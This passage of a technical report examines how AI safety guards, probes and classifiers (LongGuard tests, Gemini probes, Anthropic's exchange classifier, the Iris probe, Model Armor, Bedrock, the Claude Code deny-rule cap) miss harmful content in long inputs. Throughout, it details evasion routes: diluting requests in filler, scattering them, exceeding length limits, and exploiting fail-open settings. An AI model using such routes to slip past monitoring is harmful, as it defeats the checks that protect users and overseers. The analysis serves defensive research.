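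Routing added little to chunking. Averaged over five test sets, the guards scored 61.8 unaided, 82.2 with one fixed chunking setting and 83.6 with full routing. Routing mainly helps by leaving short texts unchunked, since none of the four chunk sizes matched the unaided guards on 256-word texts. The choice of guard mattered more than routing. Chunking raised NemotronGuard V3's F1 on the main benchmark by 29 points but PolyGuard's by only 2, because PolyGuard had lost less to begin with.

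### What the extra flags cost

F1 can rise sharply even when a check wrongly flags more harmless texts. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that the guards wrongly flagged, averaged over all six. The second and third test sets consist of answers from two other safety benchmarks, lengthened with Wikipedia text.

| Test set | Unaided | Chunked checking | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
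| *LongGuard* benchmark | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Long answers, first source | 26.3 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Long answers, second source | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

The decreases are surprising, because the routing never overturns an "unsafe" verdict and should only add flags. Probably the researchers counted unparseable answers as errors and the second check replaced some of them with a readable "safe". If so, the figures for the unaided guards include some formatting failures, and the true rise in "unsafe" verdicts on harmless texts is larger than the table shows.

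On a service where 8% of long texts are harmful, chunked checking would wrongly flag about 270 of every 1,000 texts at the benchmark's rates, compared with 156 without it.

False alarms also grew with the number of pieces, as the formula for chunked checking predicts. Without routing, 256-word chunks gave a false alarm rate of 14.2% for texts of one piece, 27.8% for 16 pieces and 45.4% for 128. With 64-word chunks, the rate reached 75.5% for the longest texts, which had 512 pieces. These increases were smaller than they would have been if each piece had independently had a 14.2% chance of raising a false alarm, in which case practically no harmless text of 128 pieces would have passed. However, most of the pieces were Wikipedia text that had already passed several guards, so chunked checking could easily raise more false alarms on ordinary documents, which have not been filtered this way.

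Chunked checking also caught 100% of many-shot prompts with all six guards. The test did not measure false alarms, because all 320 prompts were harmful. One guard improved from 10.6% to 100% mostly because it recovered from formatting failures, which had made 88.1% of its original answers unparseable.

A test set of 960 harmful requests surrounded by harmless text was harder. Mean recall rose from 65.0% to 81.3% with chunked checking and to 75.2% with sharpening. Even with chunked checking, the guards missed nearly a fifth of the requests on average. Some of these may have been split between chunks, which overlapping chunks would prevent, but Chen and colleagues did not test overlap. The guards probably failed to recognize the rest as harmful.

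With routing, chunked checking processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single ordinary check on the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. Much of the increase comes from checking a text twice whenever the first verdict is "safe". Chunked checking probably adds more tokens because it repeats the guard's instructions for each piece. Sharpening uses fewer tokens on the longest texts, but it requires access to the guard's internals, whereas an operator can apply chunked checking to a guard that runs on someone else's servers.

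### How a probe combines its scores

A probe can score every token with very little computation, but it must then combine the scores into one verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the rule for combining scores largely determines whether a probe works on long inputs. Their probes check prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks.

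Let yⱼ be the activations at token j, after some processing by a small network. The probe multiplies them by a learned vector v to get a harm score, sⱼ = v·yⱼ. Some probes also use a learned vector q to get an attention score, aⱼ = q·yⱼ. For a text of n tokens, the main pooling rules are:

- **Mean:** (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- **Softmax-weighted:** Σ e^(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ)
- **Maximum:** max over j of sⱼ
- **Rolling window:** max over t of [Σ e^(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ)], where j runs only from t − w + 1 to t, and the window w is 10 tokens

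Suppose that each of the 25 tokens in a harmful sentence scores 3, each filler token scores −1, and the probe flags any text whose combined score is above zero. If the probe averages the scores, a 40-token prompt containing the sentence gets 1.5 and is flagged, but a 40,000-token document containing it gets −0.9975, so the probe misses the sentence. Softmax weighting gives the same results if the attention scores are equal. Taking the maximum gives 3 at any length, but one harmless token that scores 3 would also trigger the probe. A ten-token rolling average gives −0.6 when that harmless token is surrounded by filler, and still gives 3 for ten harmful tokens in a row.

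Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on long inputs, mostly computer code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. The table gives the results in percent and includes two Gemini models that they prompted to act as guards.

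| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Softmax-weighted | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Softmax-weighted, trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Maximum, using the softmax-trained probe | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |

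In the paper's results, the softmax probe missed 88% of attacks on long inputs and raised no false alarms. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the paper's text attributes the failure to false alarms. To hold half the weight among 900,000 tokens, a token must score 13.7 points higher than the others, and a probe trained on short prompts is unlikely to learn such a large gap.

The same design missed only 1.3% of long attacks after training on long inputs, so softmax weighting can work at this length if training makes the attention sharp enough. But that training cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for long texts do not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe did almost as well after training only on short inputs.

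Maximum pooling has the opposite problem of flagging long harmless inputs, because at least one of their hundreds of thousands of tokens is likely to get a high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues also tried an exponential moving average, which they credit to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. Each new average is half the current token's score and half the previous average, and the probe takes the highest average. This smoothing helped, but not enough. The probe missed 1.7% of long attacks and still flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs.

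An automated search supports the general approach. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at rules resembling maximum pooling without being prompted to. Its best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs.

The rolling-window figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose this design after seeing how it performed on the test data. The published rates fit a set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe would have missed seven. Scoring every token doesn't guarantee that the probe will recognize harmful content. On other inputs, it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

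### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. The combination worked best when about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade could make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

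Most prompts never reach the larger model, which saves money but leaves the probe's most confident mistakes uncorrected. An attack that scores below the lower threshold gets through, however capable the larger model is. Someone who can test many prompts has good reason to look for such attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and that preventing these may be impossible. Google nevertheless used the findings when it deployed probes on Gemini, where even an imperfect check can stop less determined attackers.

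### Reading the answer together with the prompt

A check that reads only the prompt has to interpret scattered fragments before the answering model has put them together. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had this problem because one classifier read the prompt and another read only the answer. Attackers could get past both by scattering a request through harmless material and having the model disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with the exchange classifier, which checks each new batch of the answer together with the prompt.

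To carry out a scattered request, the answering model usually has to assemble the fragments, and the assembled request or the answer to it then appears in one place for the classifier to check. Cunningham and colleagues reused their existing prompt classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without needing to train it specially for this. They stored the processed prompt so that the software did not have to recompute it for every batch.

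To compare the systems, they paid people to look for ways to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Relative computation | Real traffic refused |
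|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate at which attackers found vulnerabilities, but two vulnerabilities are too few to establish the size of the improvement. If both systems had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. They found four methods that got all eight questions answered under the old system, after an average of 27 hours, and only one under the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The discovery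 rates cover every kind of attack, so they do not show how much the exchange classifier helped against scattered requests.

Scattering and disguising a request can make the answering model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such methods. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two lower scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

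The exchange classifier took a lot of compute, so it became the second stage of a cascade. In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combines the two scores with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The combination beat both the probe alone and the classifier alone on a fixed set of attacks, apparently because the two tended to make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both read text agreed with each other more than the probe and the classifier did.

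This system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, and its false alarm rate was lower than that, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. But the trials did not vary the length of the input, and Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the system would catch a single harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

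### Carrying a memory through the conversation

A rolling window excludes everything before its last few tokens, except for what the answering model's own activations carry forward. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe with its own memory, the Iris Cyber Probe, which researchers at the company Reflection AI built for their model Beam. At each token, the probe reduces Beam's activations to 64 numbers and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. It learns how much of the old memory to keep and how much to replace, then calculates a harm score from the result.

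The training and test data were mostly long records of agents at work. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each one harmful or harmless. These chunks were used for training and scoring, while the probe read the conversation continuously. The researchers set the thresholds so that each check flagged about 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

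| Check | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Similar probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The Iris probe's large lead on chunks almost disappears on whole conversations. Its memory mainly helps it locate the harm, which is useful for interrupting an agent before it acts. Even so, the first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, and never came in another 168. Part of the lead on chunks exists because the probe flags more readily, but it still performed better than the other checks at equal false alarm rates.

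The comparison also favours the probe because the researchers trained it on more than a million chunks labelled by the same procedure that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 (a general-purpose model) had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The labels are also imperfect. Most of the false alarms on chunks came from harmful conversations, where the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. The researchers read some of those flagged chunks, and many appeared to be harmful.

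All the checks got worse as more text came before a chunk, though the Iris probe stayed ahead. Only 29 conversations had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, and the longer conversations differed in content, so the decline may not be due to length alone. But a fixed memory of 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds only about 2,000 bits, and the lower bounds on summaries apply to it too. The probe can partly make up for this limit because Beam's activations also carry information from earlier text.

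The researchers also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had found against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The automated attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not show how well the probe would hold up against an attacker trying to evade it.

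The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of which ran to a million tokens. It did worse on isolated requests, where it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reading the text, caught 74.8% and flagged only 2.3%. Running the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when the two shared processors at the heaviest load tested, and by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor.

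### Training on long harmful inputs

Developers can also train the answering model to refuse harmful content in long inputs, which needs no separate check. The earlier of two unrelated works called *LongSafety* (the other is the benchmark by Lu and colleagues) provides about 17,000 training examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, that each pair a long input with a safe response. The harm is only in the question in some examples, and in part or all of the accompanying text in others.

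The researchers trained six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them with their own multiple-choice questions, which distinguish overlooking harm from ignoring it. The share of safe choices rose in all six models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 51.4% to 66.5% and still chose wrongly about a third of the time. Its gain was just as large on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 1.4 points at 128,000.

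Training seems to have changed how the models responded more than what they noticed. Averaged over the six models, the share of choices that showed awareness of the harm rose by 3.9 points, about half as much as the share of safe choices. The gain in safe choices was smallest where a harmful passage stood among harmless text, averaging 2.1 points, compared with more than 11 when the harm was in the question or throughout the text. Llama 3.2 3B got 9 points worse on these mixed texts, although the paper says that all the models improved on every type.

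One experiment tested whether the safety examples had to be long. It removed the long texts but kept the questions and responses, and added general training on long inputs. Safe choices rose from 43.2% to 50.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 54.5% when the safety examples were long. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 51.4% to 59.1%, compared with 63.7%. Length helped, but the short examples achieved more than 60% of the gain. Two standard sets of short safety data raised the rate of safe choices much less, so the choice of questions and responses probably matters at least as much as the length of the examples.

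The trained models' general abilities mostly held up or improved, but the researchers did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Their tests therefore cannot rule out that the models learned to choose the cautious option more often without getting better at recognizing harm. They also trained on only one task in which the whole text was harmful. The separate fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence about many-shot prompts.

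### Comparing the remedies

The trials show where each remedy is likely to fail, but the remedies cannot be ranked by their false alarm rates because the trials used different texts, thresholds and definitions of harm.

| Remedy | Coverage | Recognition | False alarms | Added cost | Intent spread across passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked checking | Every word, but boundaries can split a passage | Improves because each piece has less filler | Rose from 17% to 29% of harmless texts | Up to 1.9 times an ordinary check | Misses it unless some piece looks harmful alone |
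| Head sharpening | Whole text, up to the guard's window | Improves if the chosen heads favour the passage | Rose from 17% to 22% of harmless texts | Up to 0.8 times an ordinary check | Possible in principle, but untested |
| Rolling-window probe | Every token | Limited to the harm it was trained on | 1.2% of long harmless inputs | Almost none | Depends on the answering model's activations |
| Exchange classifier | Prompt and answer | Improves when the answer reveals the request | At most 0.04% of real traffic | 50% more than separate classifiers | Can catch it once the answer joins the pieces |
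| Iris probe | Every token, with a limited memory | Strong on agents' work, weaker on single requests | 5.4% of harmless conversations | 0.6% to 4.8% of output | Can catch it if the memory or activations keep the clues |
| Long safety training | No separate check | Small gain for a harmful passage in harmless text | Not measured | Training only | Not tested separately |

An engineer can guarantee coverage by checking the input in overlapping chunks or by using a probe that scores every token, as long as the software applies the check to the entire input. The probe takes far less compute, but only someone with access to the answering model's activations can run it. A customer who uses a model through another company's service may have to rely on chunked checking and accept more false alarms.

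The remedies also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Chunked checking can find a request that appears in one place, while an exchange classifier can catch scattered fragments once the model starts to assemble them. Running both would produce more false alarms unless the operator raised the thresholds, and none of these trials tested the two together on long inputs. A cascade reduces false alarms and computing costs by requiring more evidence before it blocks anything, but its later stages check only what the first stage sends them. In Anthropic's final system, about 94.5% of traffic never reaches the classifier that checks the whole exchange. If the first-stage probe gives a scattered request a low score throughout the answer, that classifier never checks it.

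## Records from deployed services

A safety check can't cover text it doesn't process, and commercial services limit how much text they process at once. Providers' documentation and a few reported incidents show what happens to text beyond those limits.

### Model Armor

Google Cloud has repeatedly raised the token limit of Model Armor's filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the filter read up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025 and up to 10,000 from July 28, 2025. By November 2026, Google Cloud listed a limit of 65,536. The 40,000-token document, which was four times the July 2025 limit, now fits, but a prompt that fills a million-token context window is still about 15 times too long.

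The July 2025 update also introduced the separate result for a skipped check, now called EXECUTION_SKIPPED. A detection still returns MATCH_FOUND whatever the text's length, but only a text within the limit can get NO_MATCH_FOUND. Before this change, customers had to count tokens themselves to know whether a clean result applied to the whole text.

The higher limit helps, but it might also give a customer false reassurance in place of a warning. When the limit was 10,000 tokens, a filter that found nothing in the 40,000-token document would have reported a skipped check. Now it would report no match, even if it had read the harmful sentence and failed to recognize it. In the *LongGuard* tests, many guards missed far more in long texts than in short ones, and Google Cloud's list of limits doesn't include recall figures by length.

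When a customer's software calls Model Armor directly, that software controls what happens after a skipped check. A program that blocks only on MATCH_FOUND fails open, because it treats an unchecked text like a clean one. To fail closed, it must also block on EXECUTION_SKIPPED, which would make the service useless to people with long documents. It could instead split the text and submit each piece, but this would cause more false alarms.

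Model Armor can even report a filter as skipped when the filter has detected something. Customers can write exclusion rules, which exempt chosen words or patterns from a filter, but Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter detects something in a longer text and no exclusion rule covers it in that first part, Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED, because the match might have been exempt if the rules had applied to the full text. Google Cloud presents this as a safety measure, but a program that lets skipped texts through would let this one through too. An accompanying message gives the reason for the skip, so customers who check it can tell this case from other skips.

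Model Armor also skips files and images larger than 4 MB. Its filter for malicious web addresses has no token limit but checks only the first 256 addresses. Real-time streaming, in which text arrives for checking bit by bit, has no token limit, while buffered streaming has the usual ones. Real-time streaming presumably checks the text in pieces, since no model can take in unlimited text at once. If so, it could still miss harm that appears only when distant passages are read together.

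### Azure, Bedrock and Prompt Guard

Microsoft's equivalent filter, Prompt Shields, accepts much less text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for a prompt and a combined 10,000 for up to five accompanying documents. In *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft advises checking the length of the text after a "bad request" error. TrueFoundry, which makes software for connecting applications to AI services, warns that longer prompts fail unless the customer splits them. Microsoft recommends splitting long texts for a related filter that detects violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm.

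Amazon limits its Bedrock content filters by rate. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a default of 25 "text units" per second in most regions and 200 in some. A text unit is 1,000 characters, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. The developer giulio-leone reports in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429* that any single call over 25,000 characters fails with a "too many requests" error.

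That figure is exactly 25 text units, so the apparent limit on length is probably the per-second quota. If so, the same document could pass in one region and fail in another. The 40,000-token document is about 160,000 characters, or 160 text units, which is within the default quota in Northern Virginia but over six times the quota in Ireland. The error is also misleading, because software that treats it as a temporary overload and resends the same text would probably fail every time.

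Bedrock offers the most direct measure of coverage among these services. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), each response includes the number of characters checked and the total number of characters. But the main result shows only whether the guardrail intervened, so a program that reads it and ignores the two counts could mistake a partial check for a complete one.

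Developers download Llama Prompt Guard 2 and run it themselves, so no provider rejects a text that is too long. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the model returns only "benign" or "malicious". Neither label shows whether the developer split the text into 512-token segments, as Meta recommends.

The table shows how many calls or segments each check would need for the 40,000-token document, assuming that pieces don't overlap.

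| Check | Limit | What happens to longer text | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, prompt injection filter | 65,536 tokens | Reports a match, or a skipped check if it finds none | 1 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters | Returns an error | 16 |
| Bedrock content filter, most regions | 25,000 characters, probably per second | Returns an error | 7 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Gives no warning in its label | 79 |

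A low input limit can make harmful content easier to recognize if the customer splits the text. The harmful sentence, at about 100 characters, would make up 1% of a piece sent to Prompt Shields, about 5% of a segment for Prompt Guard, and 0.06% of the text sent to Model Armor. Model Armor may split the text internally, in which case the sentence would make up a larger share of what its filter checks.

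### Who handles the failure

An error gives the customer no verdict, so other software has to decide whether the request goes ahead. Often this is a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and AI services. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that, by default, blocks the request if Azure's service fails or takes too long to answer. The gateway also splits texts over 10,000 characters and has Azure check every chunk, so a long text does not cause an error.

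A customer can reverse the default with a single setting, fail_open. They may want this because a gateway that fails closed turns an outage of the safety service into an outage of the whole product. But the setting applies to any failure of the check, so a customer who changes it to survive outages also lets through texts that make the check time out, and an attacker may be able to cause a timeout deliberately.

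Two companies can therefore use the same filter and get different protection. Giulio-leone proposed that LiteLLM, another gateway, use chunked checking for long texts sent to Bedrock, to fix checks that were failing on long conversations and large documents. The project closed the proposal without merging it.

All these limits apply to services and models that customers set up themselves. They don't show how much text is processed by a provider's internal checks, such as the probes Google runs on Gemini.

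### A cap in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer. Users can write deny rules that forbid particular commands. Agents often join several commands into a chain. If a chain exceeded a fixed number of commands, older versions of Claude Code did not check them individually or enforce the deny rules, and instead asked the user for permission. The check failed because it had a limit on how much it would examine, although it applied written rules and did not use a model to judge harm.

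The security company Adversa AI found the cap after Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code on March 31, 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), Anthropic had added the cap because checking long chains froze the user interface. In a code comment, Anthropic described asking the user as the safe default, since legitimate users don't write such long chains. Even if people typing commands don't, an agent can easily write one, especially if it is following instructions an attacker has planted in a project's files.

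Reports disagree about whether the failure was silent. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) says that the program ignored deny rules without displaying a warning. But in Adversa's own demonstration, the program displayed a prompt saying that the chain had too many parts to check individually and asking whether to proceed. The user could therefore see that the program had skipped a check, but the prompt did not mention that it had ignored the deny rules, as SecurityWeek also reports. A user who had forbidden a command could approve it without realizing that it was in the chain.

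Asking for approval falls between failing open and failing closed, and its safety depends on the person who answers. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) points out that many companies run coding agents with automatic approval, so no one reads the question. In those cases the fallback amounts to failing open, and "silently" is a fair description. The model itself offered some protection by refusing some obviously malicious commands in Adversa's tests. Adversa demonstrated the weakness but did not identify anyone harmed by it.

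Adversa suggested denying any chain too long to analyse, or comparing every part with the deny rules before applying the cap. The comparison takes little computation, unlike the fuller security analysis. Anthropic had already written a version that checked the deny rules first, but it was not yet in public builds, as SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* also reports.

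On April 4, Adversa wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the problem in version 2.1.90, citing a line in the release notes about a fix for deny rules weakening when the program could not parse a command. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, a copy of those notes, lists this fix under PowerShell, the Windows command language. Adversa had examined the code for Bash, a different command language, so the line is weak evidence that this version removed the cap.

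Anthropic's current documentation is better evidence that the problem is gone, although it doesn't date the fix. Deny rules now apply if any part of a chain matches, including parts nested inside other commands. The analysis still can't parse commands over 10,000 characters, so the program always asks about them. Anthropic also warns that a deny rule matches the text of a command and may miss the same program invoked another way. Checking more of each command would not solve that problem, because the program already checks the command against the rule and finds no match.

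In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. One of the agent's tools used to ask the user for permission whenever the record of the session was too long for the classifier's context window. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists this as a bug fixed in version 2.1.108, released on April 14, 2026.

The question was a nuisance for users, but it was also a cautious response to a check that could not read its input. The entry doesn't explain what replaced it. Anthropic may have shortened the record to fit, in which case the classifier now judges only part of the session, or it may have found a way to examine the whole record. Users would see no difference between the two.

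### OpenAI on long conversations

In the cases so far, a program met a fixed limit, but OpenAI has described a more gradual failure in ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

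This is a provider's account of its own product, so it is good evidence that the failure happens outside laboratories but much weaker evidence about the cause. Early warning signs may lose influence as messages accumulate, or the model may copy the tone of its earlier replies, as it copies examples in many-shot prompting. OpenAI separately reported that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, a recognition failure that can occur in a conversation of any length.

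About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. The Decoder reported that, after a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI said the model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

The largest change aimed at lost context came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to better use earlier context, both within and across conversations.

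Such notes could preserve details that ordinary compaction may drop, such as an earlier threat against someone whose address the user later requests. They can be short because they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but they still depend on the system detecting the early sign.

OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the improvements are relative, 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

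The 50% improvement also can't come from the same test as the earlier figure of over 95%, since a model that already responds safely 95% of the time has almost no room to improve. OpenAI built the later tests from particularly difficult cases, which probably explains the difference. A high score in long conversations therefore means little without a description of the conversations.

OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error in a note could make the model too cautious or not cautious enough in the user's later conversations. In OpenAI's tests, the notes made no meaningful difference to how much users liked ordinary conversations.

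### Why the records give no failure rate

These records show that safety checks receive inputs they can't fully read, and that products handle this in very different ways. They don't show how often harmful content gets through as a result. Estimating that would require knowing how many texts exceed a limit, how many of those contain something harmful in the unread part, and how many of those the customer's software lets through. A provider could count the texts over its limit, but it may not know what its customers do when a check is skipped.

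The number of known incidents also doesn't establish a rate. The cap in Claude Code became public because the source code leaked, and similar caps may exist in products whose code has never leaked. Documentation is an imperfect record too. Google Cloud's release notes for May 2025 gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for every Model Armor filter, while its mid-2025 overview of the service listed 10,000 for some filters and 130,000 for another. Documentation also describes how a service should behave, and an operator can confirm that it behaves that way only by sending it a text over the limit.

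Providers could at least publish how many checks they skip, without revealing anything about any customer's text. Most skipped texts would presumably be harmless, so the number would be an upper limit on how many harmful texts providers missed by skipping checks.
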